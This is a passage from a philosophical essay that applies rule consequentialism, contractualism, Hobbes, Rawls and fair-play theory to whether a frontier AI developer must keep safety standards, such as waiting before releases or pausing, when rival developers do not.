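Under the conditional rule, one or two adopters follow the voluntary standard because the condition isn't met. Three adopters all follow the full standard, unless they get stuck at the voluntary one while each waits for the others. That would be a second stable outcome, of the kind Donald Regan analysed. The conditional rule averages 65, which is better than either competing rule, and it is also the best on the optimistic weights, with 28.5. No other rule in the table does better at any level, so Parfit's version supports it too. A developer that accepted this rule would keep to its voluntary standard for now, and would have to move to the full one when the others did.

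However, universal acceptance gives no reason to prefer the conditional rule to the plain one. When everyone follows the full standard, nobody uses the fallback, and both rules score 10. So does a much worse rule, which tells developers to follow the full standard if everyone else does and otherwise to release every model untested. Parfit noticed the same problem with pacifism. "Never be violent unless someone else is violent first, and then kill as many people as you can" does as well as plain pacifism in a world where everyone complies. Adding a clause that applies only when others don't comply never lowers a rule's score.

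Hooker would break such ties by choosing the rule closest to conventional morality. This probably rules out mass killing, but Podgorski points out that it does so only because conventional morality happens to oppose mass killing. Perl objects that a moral realist, who thinks moral facts don't depend on our attitudes, can't let convention settle what is right. The tie-breaker is even less helpful for frontier AI, because the conventions are a few years old and the companies whose conduct is in question wrote most of them.

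Evaluating rules at lower levels of acceptance eliminates the reckless rider, which with two adopters would lead to a harm of 100, compared with 65 under the conditional rule. But it doesn't eliminate a rider that improves the results. Suppose a developer proposes to follow the conditional rule except in the exact circumstances of its next release, when it will do whatever has the best consequences. If the theory counts the effects of following the rule in those circumstances, the amended rule scores at least as well as the original. The developer can then add another exception for the release after that. Podgorski argues that versions of the theory that judge rules by people's compliance turn into act consequentialism in this way.

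Versions of rule consequentialism based on acceptance have a partial defence, because people internalise a simple rule more easily than one with many exceptions. Simple rules for companies have a similar advantage. An outside auditor can check whether a developer waited 14 days before a release. If the rule allows an earlier release whenever the developer sincerely judges it better, the auditor will find compliance much harder to check.

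### What happens when one developer acts alone

The result in this example depends mostly on the figures for partial adoption. If restraint by one or two developers helped, the full standard might lead to a harm of 80 with one adopter and 55 with two, instead of 110 and 90. It would then do better than the voluntary standard at every level of adoption above zero. The conditional rule would also lose its advantage, because a developer that fell back to the voluntary standard would give up some of the benefit of acting alone.

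| Way of comparing the rules | If acting alone backfires (110 and 90) | If it helps (80 and 55) |
|---|---|---|
| Universal acceptance | Full and conditional tie | Full and conditional tie |
| Two-thirds acceptance (after Hooker) | Voluntary and conditional tie | Full |
| Average of all levels (Ridge) | Conditional | Full |
| Optimistic weights (after Tobia) | Conditional | Full |
| Each rule's best level (Smith) | Full and conditional tie | Full and conditional tie |
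| Best at every level, counting ties (Parfit) | Conditional | Full |

Ridge's average is especially sensitive to the assumed effect of lone restraint. If a lone adopter of the full standard had no effect, so that harm stayed at 100, the full and voluntary standards would tie at 75. His preference for the voluntary standard over the full one therefore depends on the claim that lone restraint increases harm, which is much stronger than the claim that it is useless.

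Anthropic has given reasons for and against restraint by a single developer. It argues against pausing alone on the assumption that this would backfire, but if Amodei is right about a "Race to the Top", rivals might soon follow a developer that adopts a standard first.

Moral intuition isn't much use for settling what effects a rule would have. Perl (2023), in *Some Question-Begging Objections to Rule Consequentialism*, imagines a development economist who compares societies with different rules about when one may sacrifice a person's toe to save someone else's life. The rules affect how safe people feel and how many risks they take. A philosopher's strong opinions about which rule is best give the economist no reason to set her findings aside. Similarly, an executive's confidence that unilateral safety measures backfire is no reason to set aside evidence about their effects.

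### Worlds that a developer cannot bring about

Podgorski objects to any theory that determines what someone ought to do by evaluating worlds that differ from ours in more than that person's own choices. He thinks changing the level of acceptance doesn't address this problem. A developer whose rivals refuse to cooperate can't create a world where all developers accept a rule, or even one where two thirds do.

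He makes the point with imaginary devices called utility landmines. A "goodmine" produces enormous benefits if some exact condition holds, and a "badmine" destroys the universe if its condition holds. Suppose a goodmine will go off if everyone accepts a rule to do a jumping jack every day at noon, and a badmine will go off if anyone does a jumping jack at noon while some people don't accept the rule. Some people in fact don't accept it, but the universal-acceptance version of rule consequentialism still requires you to jump, which would destroy the universe.

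The revised versions of rule consequentialism have the same problem. Someone could set the goodmine to go off at 90% acceptance to defeat Hooker's version, or at every level above 80% to outweigh the other levels in Ridge's average. The rule about avoiding disasters in Hooker's ideal code doesn't help if the goodmine requires everyone to accept an unconditional duty to jump.

Podgorski also describes "duds", landmines that you can't set off and can't pressure anyone else to set off or avoid. Learning about a dud shouldn't change what you ought to do. The three-developer example can contain something very similar. Suppose two developers will never adopt the full standard, and researchers then discover that universal adoption would have led to a harm of 60 instead of 10. On the universal-acceptance version, the remaining developer's duty switches from the full standard to the voluntary one.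 Yet the discovery concerns a situation that will never arise, and each of the developer's options has the same effects as before.

But a leading AI company may have considerable influence on whether two competitors adopt a rule, whereas an ordinary person has almost none on whether 90% of humanity accepts one. If the company can get those competitors to join, universal adoption is a realistic possibility.

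Portmore (2015), in *Parfit on Reasons and Rule Consequentialism*, gives this sort of power a central role. In one case, five miners will drown unless Abe pushes a button and Beatrice then pushes another. Beatrice won't push hers because she doesn't know she needs to, but Abe could tell her. Portmore thinks Abe has a reason to push his button, since he can ensure that both of them act. If he couldn't communicate with her, pushing it would be pointless.

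A developer that has never proposed terms to its rivals has a weak case for citing their refusal to join. If it has proposed reasonable terms and they have refused, Portmore's argument counts against a duty to follow the full standard alone, at least where that duty rests on how good it would be if everyone followed the standard. Portmore concludes that either rule consequentialism is false or we sometimes lack sufficient reason to do what morality requires.

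Podgorski accepts that people can have reasons based on what a group does together, provided the group is actually doing it. Someone who drives a getaway car takes part in a robbery, and this counts against driving even if the robbers would have managed without the driver. A developer that releases a dangerous model might likewise be taking part in a reckless race, even if its rivals would have caused the same harm anyway. Podgorski is more doubtful about duties to contribute when other people's inaction has already made the contribution futile. His distinction supports refusing a reckless release more strongly than it supports spending money on a safeguard that works only if everybody has it.

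Podgorski's argument is also compatible with evaluating laws and institutions by imagining everyone under them. If the full standard would do the most good when everyone followed it, that is a strong reason to make it law, but on his view it doesn't follow that one developer must comply before the law exists. He thinks the problem extends to contractualism, at least in its usual forms.

### Judging rules by what people actually do

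Perl proposes to keep rule consequentialism but stop evaluating rules by imaginary worlds. On his Patterned View, the best rules must be general, so nobody can write an exception for themselves by name. A rule's score is the good minus the bad that actually results from acts it classifies as right, and the best rules are those with the highest score.

Perl's main example is a sheriff who can't solve a murder. A mob will hang five people unless he pins the crime on one, so framing an innocent man would save four lives on balance. If he can get away with it, one frame-up won't destroy public trust in the courts. But many fair trials together sustain that trust, which Perl assumes is worth more than all the benefits of successful frame-ups. The trust counts in favor of a rule requiring fair trials but not a rule permitting frame-ups, so the frame-up is wrong. Duds make no difference, because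 nothing they would do ever happens.

Suppose two of the three developers already keep to the voluntary standard and nobody has ever followed the full one. The harm those two have prevented counts in favour of the voluntary standard, and the full standard has no comparable record. A developer might worry that this way of judging rules always favours existing practice. Perl considers a society that gives out jobs by patronage and will never switch to appointing people on merit. On his account, the best rules include a fallback that favours greater benefits over lesser ones, and an official who appoints on merit satisfies it. By the same reasoning, a developer would be obliged to adopt the full standard now if doing so did more good than keeping to the voluntary one. Whether it would do more good is the issue in the dispute about acting alone.

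Perl also counts good that will actually happen later, so if all developers eventually adopt the full standard, those future benefits may already help to make it the right rule. Nobody knows whether they will adopt it. Perl suggests that a version of his view could count practices that have a reasonable chance of being adopted. Developers would then have to estimate the chances of cooperation, much as they must on Tobia's approach.

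Perl also discusses a case of Smith's that resembles the developers' position. A river stays healthy if 90% of the factories beside it dispose of their waste elsewhere. If too many are already polluting it, one more factory's restraint costs money and achieves nothing. Perl thinks that factory may pollute too if it reasonably believes the river can't be saved, a permission that traditional rule consequentialists struggle to explain. On a healthy river, it must do its part even if its own waste would make no difference. If it can't tell which kind of river it is on, the answer depends on how much good such restraint does across all the rivers. AI developers are often unsure in this way, but they have few similar cases to learn from.

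Rumbold (2024) argues in *Does the Patterned View Avoid the Ideal Worlds Objection?* that the Patterned View doesn't avoid the ideal-world problem. He imagines a game show in which two contestants save the most lives if they both press a green button, as every previous pair has done. This time one contestant announces that she won't press green, and her partner could still save some people by pressing red. Under the Patterned View he should press green, because that rule has an excellent record, and nobody is saved. Rumbold attributes the problem to judging an act by consequences the agent can't affect, which can be real as well as imaginary.

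A safety standard could acquire the same kind of record. Suppose all three developers followed one for ten years and it prevented a great deal of harm, and then two abandoned it. The third might have to keep following it because of those ten years, even if doing so alone had become dangerous. A conditional rule would let it stop, and Rumbold accepts that the Patterned View can give such rules a definite score where traditional versions often can't. But he argues that if someone else followed the conditional rule years later and caused an unrelated disaster, this could lower the rule's score enough to bring the problem back.

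Rumbold also worries about rules that permit only the acts that turned out well. If a rule permits secret affairs that nobody discovers, judging it by its consequences counts the pleasure but leaves out most of the pain. A developer could likewise propose a rule that permits releasing untested models when no accident follows. Judging that rule would count the benefits of every lucky release and leave out the harm from the unlucky ones, though a company deciding whether to test its model can't know which kind of release it will be. Perl might reject the rule as not general enough, but he doesn't say exactly how general a rule has to be.

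## Contractualism: who could reasonably object

If a developer keeps its 14-day wait while its rival doesn't wait at all, does it have to wait longer to make up for the rival? Fukuma (2022), in *Should We Take Up the Slack?*, argues that people who have done their own share may decline to do more only if they have a reason that those affected would find acceptable. His view is a form of contractualism and adapts a test that the philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed in 1998.

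### Scanlon's test

Under Scanlon's test, one compares principles by the complaints that individuals could make about them:

1. List the principles that people could adopt for the situation.
2. Work out what burdens each principle would put on people in each position if it were generally accepted.
3. Find the strongest complaint that any one person could make about each principle.
4. Reject a principle if there is an alternative to which nobody has an equally serious complaint.

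An act is wrong if the surviving principles forbid it. Suikkanen's *Contractualism* illustrates this with a case in which equipment at a television station has fallen on a man called Jones during the World Cup final and is giving him agonising electric shocks. Saving him would interrupt the broadcast for fifteen minutes, and millions of people are watching. Jones's complaint about being left there is far stronger than any one viewer's complaint about missing part of the match, and the viewers can't add their complaints together, so the station must cut the broadcast.

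Complaints must also rest on reasons anyone in that position would have, such as injury or poverty, not on personal tastes. People can object to how a principle distributes burdens as well as to how heavy the burdens are. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, a lawn will survive if 90% of people keep off it. People could still object to a principle that let only a privileged racial minority walk on it, even though the grass would survive.

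Under these restrictions, an AI company's lost profits count only as losses to particular employees, investors and customers, because a company isn't a person. If a hundred million customers each wait 46 more days for a better product, their annoyance can't be added up to outweigh one death. A developer that says it must stay at the frontier for the sake of safety is claiming that the people exposed to the risk would be worse off if it fell behind, which isn't a complaint of its own.

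### The ideal-world problem again

Scanlon has a good reason for imagining general acceptance in the second step. Suppose you have a spare $20 and could either see a film or feed someone hungry. The hungry person's complaint is stronger than yours, so if we judged this act alone, you would have to give the money away, and the next $20 too. But Salomon (2024), in *Maxim and Principle Contractualism*, points out that if everyone lived by a principle of always giving, nobody would have enough control over their life to make plans. This is a serious objection to the principle, and it supports a more moderate duty to give.

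The same assumption leads to the ideal-world problem. Salomon imagines "Vindictive World", where poverty would end if people generally gave to charity. They don't, and the people who run the charities resent this so much that they use the few donations they get to do more harm than good. The poor could reject any principle that let the well-off keep their money, because general giving would end poverty. Scanlon's test therefore requires a well-off person to donate, even though the donation will hurt people.

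The full standard can have the same structure. In the earlier example, it greatly reduced harm if all three developers adopted it but increased harm if only one did. People at risk could reject a principle that let developers do less than the full standard, because they would be safer if every developer followed it. A lone developer would then have to adopt the full standard and put those same people in greater danger.

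Kant's test has a related weakness. *Parfit's 'Triple Theory' and its Troubles* (McNaughton and Rawling, 2014) explains the test with the example of someone who borrows money on a promise he won't keep. His maxim, the personal principle behind his act, is to make lying promises whenever he can gain by it. If everyone lived by that maxim, nobody would believe a promise, and he couldn't gain by making one. He therefore can't will that everyone follow the maxim.

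Under Kant's law-of-nature formula, one tests a maxim by imagining it as a law that everybody's behaviour follows. Rumbold (2024), in *The ideal worlds objection*, includes this formula among the theories that face the objection. For example, a maxim of neither stealing model weights nor guarding one's own seems to pass, even though developers need to guard their weights as long as there are thieves.

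Derek Parfit revised Kant's formula into what he called Kantian Contractualism. It holds that everyone ought to follow the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally will. Hooker (2021), in *Parfit’s Final Arguments in Normative Ethics*, explains that people may choose principles out of concern for themselves, for those close to them or for everyone impartially. They can't appeal to what is already right or wrong, since that would be circular. Parfit thought the impartial reasons would be strong enough to settle the choice, because principles for everyone at all times and places affect so many people. He concluded that Kantian contractualists should choose the principles whose universal acceptance would make things go best. This conclusion would again commit a lone developer to the full standard.

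Parfit hoped to show that Kantians, contractualists and rule consequentialists were climbing the same mountain from different sides. But Hooker notes that Scanlon would have to let people add up their complaints before his contractualism could agree with the other two theories, and McNaughton and Rawling object that agreement proves little when someone has modified the theories to produce it. Their agreement is also poor evidence about what a developer should do when rivals have not joined a standard, because all three theories rely on imagining general acceptance.

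### Changing the principle or the test

Contractualists could build a condition into the principle, such as "give to charity unless giving isn't customary". Salomon thinks the poor could reject this principle. Giving isn't customary in Vindictive World, so if everyone there accepted the principle tomorrow, it would excuse them all and poverty would continue. The conditional rule for developers has the same fault if they all wait for someone else to start.

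One could repair the rule by requiring only that the others be willing to join. But Salomon (2025) argues in *What If Everyone Did That?* that contractualists face the same tie between conditional and unconditional rules as rule consequentialists do.

Contractualists could also imagine a moral code that not everyone accepts. In *Hooker's Rule-Consequentialism and Scanlon's Contractualism*, Suikkanen tentatively reads Scanlon as assuming 100% acceptance, but thinks a contractualist could use Hooker's 90% instead. He prefers to let the level vary. On his approach, each moral code includes guidance on teaching it to the next generation, and acceptance settles at whatever level that teaching can sustain. A safety standard could similarly include a duty to recruit other developers, and contractualists could judge it by how many adopters it would probably keep.

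This seems better than a fixed percentage, but when a developer's rivals have refused to join, the number who have joined may still be below the expected number. Salomon also agrees with Podgorski that changing the level doesn't solve the problem, since one can redesign Vindictive World to defeat any level. In *Solving the ideal worlds problem*, Perl offers his Patterned View as a model for contractualists too, though they would then have to answer Rumbold's objections to it.

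A more drastic reply is to stop judging general principles and, as act contractualists do, consider only the complaints against a particular act. Act contractualists get Vindictive World right, but they can't explain why you may ever go to the cinema. Salomon's alternative, maxim contractualism, is to judge one person's policy over time while holding everyone else's behaviour fixed. Standing up a friend for coffee might do no harm once, but doing it repeatedly would hurt them, and he thinks this explains why even the first time is wrong. Likewise, releasing one model a week early could be harmless even if a policy of early releases isn't. Since this approach holds rivals' behaviour fixed, a developer never has to adopt a standard that would backfire. The difficulty is that one person's policy often makes little difference to a problem that many people cause together.

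### Fukuma's account of taking up the slack

Contractualists can also write principles for situations where others have not done their part. Fukuma considers two such situations. In one, three boys are drowning and three bystanders could each save a boy by getting their suits wet, but two of them do nothing. The third could try to save all the boys but might drown. In the other, world poverty would end if everyone in rich countries gave 5% of their income, but some extremely rich people give nothing. He compares three views of what the people who comply must do.

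| View | One's own share | Other people's shares |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | A duty, but nobody may enforce it | No duty |
| Responsive | An enforceable duty | An enforceable duty |
| Arbitrary | An enforceable duty | Up to the individual, who must be able to justify refusing |

Fukuma first applies Scanlon's test to the rescue case. The boys could reject the conservative view because it leaves two of them to die, and the rescuer could reject the responsive view because it would require him to risk his life after he had done his share. That leaves the arbitrary view. In the poverty case, the test favors the responsive view, because the poor may lose their lives and the givers lose only money. But Fukuma thinks it is ad hoc to switch views between cases, and that Scanlon's test sets no sensible limit on how much to give. He therefore defends the arbitrary view in both cases.

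He calls his theory contractualist-constructivism. It is constructivist because people work out their duty by deliberating about the situation and their own circumstances, including how much risk would be excessive for them. A rescuer with many dependants might reasonably stop sooner than a fit, single one. It is contractualist because the people directly affected, if they are reasonable, must be able to share the rescuer's reasons, though they needn't think the rescuer did the right thing. A bereaved family could reject the rescuer's reason and still accept that the decision was not inappropriate in the rescuer's position.

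A developer that waited 14 days but refused to wait 60 might say that the longer wait would have lost it staff and customers. The public would probably accept this more easily from a company close to bankruptcy than from one with a year's lead. But Fukuma expects the affected people to evaluate the decision after it is made, which is too late if the danger is a global catastrophe. He also lets people set their own limits on sacrifice, and a company has a financial interest in setting its limit low. Treating his two cases differently is also not clearly ad hoc, since giving away more money is very different from risking one's life.

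### Three principles for a developer

Suppose a developer's rivals have refused to adopt the full standard, although some follow the voluntary one. The developer could do nothing until everyone joins, follow the voluntary standard, or meet the full standard alone. Different people would have different complaints about these options.

| Who might complain | Do nothing until all join | Keep the voluntary standard | Meet the full standard alone |
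|---|---|---|---|
| People exposed to the risk | They lose protection that would cost little | They lose any extra protection from the full standard | They are in more danger if acting alone backfires |
| The developer's staff and investors | Little to complain of | Modest costs | They may lose jobs or savings |
| People who would benefit from the technology | No delay | A short delay | A longer delay, unless a rival provides the same benefits |
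| Other adopters of the voluntary standard | They pay for precautions that this developer skips | None | They may face pressure to do the same |

The principle that a developer may do nothing until everyone joins is the easiest to reject. Someone could die in an accident that an easy precaution would have prevented, and nobody has an equally serious complaint about the voluntary standard, provided that it places little burden on developers and does some good.

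The choice between the other two depends on what waiting the extra 46 days would achieve. If it would save lives, the people exposed to the risk could reject the voluntary standard, because losing a job is less serious than dying. This could be extremely demanding, since a company might have to accept its own collapse. If the wait would achieve nothing, skipping it would not harm the exposed people, and the staff could reasonably object to losing their jobs over it. If the wait would backfire, the exposed people would have the strongest objection to it.

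A patient might also die because the delay made a drug that the model helped to discover arrive 46 days late. That death is as serious as one in an accident, and when complaints are similarly serious, Scanlon lets the number of people on each side break the tie. But if a rival's model would have found the same drug just as soon, the patient has little reason to object to the careful developer's delay.

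### To whom a developer owes safety

If a developer has a duty to the public to make its AI safe, it still has that duty when a rival is reckless, because the public has done nothing to forfeit its claim. But the rival's conduct can affect what the developer should do. If it means that a precaution would put people in greater danger, they have no claim to that precaution.

The developer might instead owe safety to other developers as a term of cooperation. This would fit contractarianism, which has roots in Hobbes and is a different theory from contractualism. Under contractarianism, morality consists of cooperation that benefits self-interested people, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. A developer whose rivals refuse to cooperate gets no restraint in return for its own, so it may have no reason to keep restraining itself.

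Contractualists can also recognise duties of fairness between developers. Salomon thinks that asking "what if everyone did that?" is a way of complaining that someone is making an exception of himself. A person who litters in a clean neighbourhood relies on the neighbours to carry their own rubbish home. But whether an exception is unfair depends on what the others want. A farmer who leaves to become a dentist treats her neighbours unfairly if they would all like to leave too, but not if they love farming. Developers are probably more like the farmers who want to leave, since most would rather not wait, so one that abandons a shared standard treats the others unfairly.

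This complaint doesn't apply if nobody else is contributing. Salomon's example is someone who drives a gas-guzzling car to work when no one has begun to cut their emissions. The driver isn't relying on anyone else's restraint. Similarly, the only developer to adopt a standard could drop it without being unfair to its rivals. If one rival had joined and another hadn't, dropping the standard could still be unfair to the one that had.

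Unfairness can also be outweighed. Salomon imagines a village where everyone fishes with small nets, and one person considers using a trawler and spending the extra income on the community. The others could ask why he should be the one to do it, but Salomon leaves open whether the benefits would justify using the trawler. A developer that dropped a shared standard to pay for safety research would face the same question.

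Salein (2025), in *Leaving Principle Contractualism Behind?*, describes a case that this kind of fairness can't explain. The wind carries all the litter from a fortunate neighbourhood into a less fortunate one. Someone who litters upwind gains nothing from their neighbours' restraint, because the streets there would be clean anyway. Littering still seems wrong, and the residents downwind have the most obvious complaint. But one person's litter harms them too little to support a serious complaint by itself, so Salein uses the case to defend general principles.

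The case also resembles AI development because most of the people a dangerous model could harm don't work for developers and have never agreed to terms with them. At least part of the duty must be owed to the public. If safety were only a matter of fairness between developers, they could all agree to abandon it and nobody would have a complaint, which seems clearly wrong.

### Small risks to very many people

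The public's claim is harder to assess when the risk to each person is tiny. Suppose skipping a precaution gives each of 8 billion people an extra one-in-a-million chance of dying. On average, 8,000 more people would die, but under Scanlon's test the people at risk can't combine their complaints.

Who could reasonably object depends partly on when one judges the complaints. On ex ante views, people object before anyone knows who will be harmed, so they must discount a possible harm by its probability. On ex post views, they object afterwards, so someone who has died can object to the death without discounting it, however unlikely it was.

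The ex ante and ex post approaches both have awkward results. Suikkanen considers a policy of forcing a few randomly chosen people to undergo painful and dangerous medical experiments. If each person has a 99.9% chance of a benefit worth 100 and a 0.1% chance of a harm worth −1,000, the policy has an expected value of 98.9 for everyone. It may therefore be acceptable ex ante, but the victims can reject it ex post.

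In another case, a virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The other protects each child completely with 99.9% probability and otherwise fails, so about a thousand will die. Every child has better prospects with the second vaccine, but ex post contractualists have to choose the first. Suikkanen notes that Scanlon originally took the ex post view and later changed his mind.

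A release that benefits the same people it endangers is somewhat like the second vaccine. People who gain nothing from the model have a stronger complaint, because no benefit offsets their risk.

It also matters whether the deaths would happen separately or all at once. Suikkanen distinguishes two ex ante calculations. The first takes the highest expected burden that any one person faces. The second takes the burden on the worst-off person in each possible outcome and averages those burdens, weighted by probability. The results below count a death as a burden of 1.

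| | Separate one-in-a-million risks | A one-in-a-million chance that everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of deaths | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Highest expected burden on any person | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| Expected burden on whoever is worst off | Almost 1 | 0.000001 |

Suppose an employee would certainly lose her job because of the precaution, and that this counts as a thousandth of a death. If each person faces a separate risk of death, her complaint is stronger than theirs when we compare everyone's prospects, but weaker when we consider whoever ends up worst off, since someone will almost certainly die. If everyone would die together, her complaint is stronger on both calculations, and the result would be the same if the catastrophe could kill only one person.

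Contractualists can still condemn large catastrophic risks. If skipping the precaution carried a 1% chance of killing everyone, each person's complaint would be 0.01, ten times the employee's. Judging the developer's policy over time also strengthens each person's complaint a little, but at a risk of one in a million per decision, it would take more than a thousand decisions to outweigh the lost job. But Scanlon doesn't claim that contractualism covers all of morality. One could accept that no individual has a strong enough complaint and still think that 8,000 expected deaths are a decisive reason to take the precaution.

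## Partial compliance: what is owed when others do not do their part

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes warned that someone who kept every promise where nobody else did would "make himself a prey to others". He therefore argued that his laws of nature, the rules that let people live in peace, oblige us in two ways. They always bind "in foro interno", meaning that everyone must want them to take effect. They bind "in foro externo", in conduct, only when people have "sufficient security" that others will follow them too. Hobbes thought that anyone who has this security and still breaks the rules is choosing war.

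A developer whose rivals take no precautions might claim the same exemption, but Hobbes meant it for those facing "certain ruin", and a company could lose quite a few customers during a 14-day wait without coming close to ruin. He also says that the inner obligation requires "an unfeigned and constant endeavour". A developer that cited the lack of common rules while lobbying against them would fail this requirement, however reckless its rivals were.

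Hobbes also argues that fear that the other side won't perform voids a covenant only if it comes from something new, because a fact that didn't stop someone from promising can't excuse them from performing. He was writing about agreements between parties, and a published safety standard may not be one. Still, a company that adopted its standard knowing that DeepSeek had none can hardly cite DeepSeek's lack of one as a reason to drop it. An unexpectedly dangerous DeepSeek model would be a better reason, because the company wouldn't have known about it when it adopted the standard.

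Another of his rules is that people making peace may not reserve a right for themselves that they wouldn't grant to everyone else. A developer with a competitor clause should therefore accept the same clause in its rivals' policies.

The comparison with a state of nature has limits. Hobbes thought that covenants of mutual trust had no force until some power could compel people to keep them. The US government already has the power to make all American developers wait, though it hasn't used it so far. No authority has that power over both American and Chinese developers.

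### Rawls and the second-best response

John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) is mostly about a society whose members comply with just rules, but one duty it describes applies to societies like ours. People must comply with just institutions that exist and apply to them, and must help create those that don't exist yet, at least when they can do so without much sacrifice. Nobody has set up the full standard as an institution, so this duty requires a developer to help establish it, perhaps by supporting legislation or offering terms to its rivals, but not to behave as if it were already in place.

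Rawls also thought reformers needed an account of full compliance to give them a target. Kugelberg and Stemplowska, in *Partial Compliance Theory*, use an example from David Estlund to explain how a target can mislead. Pill A would cure your pain but cause nausea that is worse than the pain. Pill B stops the nausea, so the best treatment is to take both. If you can't get pill B, you shouldn't assume that you ought to take pill A just because it would bring you closer to the best treatment in one respect.

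A pause may backfire unless rivals join it. But the standard includes several measures, and not all of them depend on other companies. For example, an outside evaluator can find a fault in one developer's model whatever the others do. A developer should therefore consider each measure separately rather than reject the whole standard because pausing alone would do harm.

### Fair play among adopters

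Legal and political philosophers have argued that abandoning a shared standard is unfair to those who keep it. In 1955 H. L. A. Hart argued that people who limit their own freedom under the rules of a joint enterprise have a right to similar restraint from those who have benefited from theirs. Rawls developed this into a principle of fair play, which binds a person only if the scheme is just and the person has voluntarily accepted its benefits or taken advantage of the opportunities it offers.

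Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI agreed that each would wait 14 days. Each would gain time to test its models without the other overtaking it. If OpenAI benefited from Anthropic's wait and then skipped its own, it would be exploiting Anthropic's restraint.

It is less clear that developers with separate policies are engaged in a joint enterprise, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each wrote their own thresholds. The Seoul commitments are a better candidate for a joint enterprise because twenty companies accepted the same text. Fair play therefore supports a stronger complaint against Zhipu, which accepted that text but did not publish a policy, than against DeepSeek, which did not accept it.

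Whether the principle applies to DeepSeek depends on what counts as accepting a benefit. Robert Nozick objected to the principle in 1974 with the example of neighbours who set up a public address system and assign everyone a day to entertain the rest. You sometimes enjoy listening from your window, but Nozick thinks you needn't give up a day when your turn comes. DeepSeek's staff are safer if American companies prevent a catastrophe, but they never asked for this protection and could hardly refuse it.

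A company that went after a pausing rival's customers would be acting more deliberately. But a safety standard doesn't exist to supply non-members with customers, so it is doubtful that taking those customers meets Rawls's condition. If a non-member is endangering the public, that is a much better complaint against it, and the complaint doesn't depend on membership.

### Murphy's limit on cost

Fair play gives little guidance on how much a careful developer must sacrifice when others refuse. Liam Murphy (2000), in *Moral demands in nonideal theory*, holds that beneficence, the duty to promote other people's well-being, shouldn't demand more of someone who complies than it would if everyone complied. *Give Till It Hurts?* quotes his complaint: "Surely I should only have to do my own fair share." He objects to utilitarianism because he thinks it is unfair to people who comply when others don't,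 not because it demands too much, so he could accept a heavy burden if everyone were carrying one.

Invented numbers can illustrate the limit. Suppose each developer bears a burden of 5 in a joint pause, but a developer that pauses alone bears 30 because customers and staff leave for companies that haven't paused. Keeping the voluntary standard imposes a burden of 4.

| What the developer does | Cost to it | Within the limit? |
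|---|---|---|
| Pauses with everyone else | 5 | Yes; this cost sets the limit |
| Pauses alone | 30 | No |
| Keeps the voluntary standard while others don't | 4 | Yes |

Under Murphy's limit, the developer need not pause alone, but it must still follow the voluntary standard. That leaves 1 of the 5 it owes unspent. If the cost of a lone pause rose evenly with its length, and the full pause lasted 60 days, this would pay for two more days. The developer could probably do more good by spending it on something else, such as sharing its safety tests. Its rivals' refusal limits what it owes to 5 but does not excuse it from contributing.

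The result holds only if a joint pause would burden each developer more than the voluntary standard does, and it might not. Nobody overtakes anybody during a joint pause, so the burden on each developer could be only 3. The limit would then fall to 3, below the voluntary standard's burden of 4. This is an odd consequence of Murphy's view, because the less developers would have to sacrifice if they cooperated, the less each of them owes when they don't. A developer released in this way might still have to keep the standard because it had promised to.

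David Miller also defends fair shares, but his version may lead to a different result. As Fukuma quotes him, justice requires "contributing your fair share, neither more nor less". The developer owes 5 if its share is a cost, but it may owe the whole pause, even at a cost of 30, if its share is an action. Philosophers can usually ignore this distinction because in their standard example, a rescue, saving one child costs about the same whether or not anyone else helps. Kugelberg and Stemplowska describe the fair-share view in terms of cost, but an agreement usually assigns actions.

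The examples in Miller's chapter *Taking up the slack?* (2013) include fishing quotas and national targets for greenhouse gas emissions. He assumes that the parties can divide their collective responsibility fairly, so that each knows what it has to do. Frontier developers have no such division. They don't agree on what the full standard should contain, let alone on whether the leading company should wait longer than the others.

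Fukuma reports that Miller considers three responses when others fail to do their part: doing your original share, doing more to make up for their failure, or doing less to bring your contribution closer to theirs. Miller broadly favours the first. His view therefore does not support a developer that lowers its safeguards towards those of its least careful rival, which OpenAI's adjustment clause would allow within limits.

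### Taking up the slack

People who would benefit from more help can reply to Murphy that they shouldn't have to suffer for other people's moral failings either, and that their suffering would be much more serious than the helper's (*fair shares and others responsibilities*, 2008). Fukuma attributes a similar point to Michael Ridge. If some people shirk, somebody bears an unfair burden, because either the helpers do extra or the people in need go without.

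Kugelberg and Stemplowska discuss a case from Peter Singer in which ten adults could each save any number of ten drowning children, but nine of them leave. It seems clear that the tenth should save all the children if that would not demand too much of her, just as she should if a fallen tree had kept the others away. Similarly, suppose an electricity shortage had raised the cost of a developer's pause to 30, and the danger was serious enough that the developer ought to pause anyway. It is hard to see why the public should lose that protection if a reckless rival causes the extra cost instead.

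Miller answers that rivals, unlike trees and electricity shortages, are responsible for what they do. On this view, the harm that remains after a developer has done its share is the rivals' fault alone, so it would be wrong to make the developer remedy it. But Kugelberg and Stemplowska note that we don't normally refuse to help the victim of a crime on the grounds that the criminal ought to be the one to put things right.

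They also object that Murphy has to fix everyone's share at a particular moment. If one adult reaches the pond at 10.05 and another twenty seconds later, there is no obvious time at which to count them. The group of frontier AI developers also changes, as new companies reach the frontier and others fall behind. And if one adult quickly saves all ten children, the other nine adults have nobody left to save, so their duties must depend on what others have done. We could instead divide the work again whenever someone leaves. If five of the ten adults walked away, the remaining five would have to save two children each.

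Murphy's critics disagree about whether he exempts some emergencies from his principle. Kugelberg and Stemplowska say he thinks it may not apply to some special rescues but would apply to repeated ones. Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, takes him to apply it even to rescuing drowning children. Ordinary model releases are more like repeated rescues, since a developer may face several release decisions a year.

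Finley thinks Murphy is right that taking up others' slack is unfair but wrong about who is at fault. A person who could help and culpably doesn't is a "burden dumper", who wrongs both the people in need and the person who has to help them instead. Anja Karnein similarly separates what we owe to people in need from our dealings with others who share the duty. On her view, as Finley explains it, the unfairness doesn't reduce the duty to take up slack, but it may affect what compensation the shirkers owe afterwards.

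Garrett Cullity, in *The Moral Demands of Affluence* (2004), starts from the duty to save someone in front of you and asks what could excuse a person from helping people further away. He allows people to keep the things that make their lives worth living, such as friendships and serious projects, so his limit depends on what a person would have to give up to help rather than on their share of the total. Berg (2015), in *Studies in Ideal and Non-Ideal Theory*, also argues that some non-consequentialist theories can, without making extreme demands, require us to do more when others do less.

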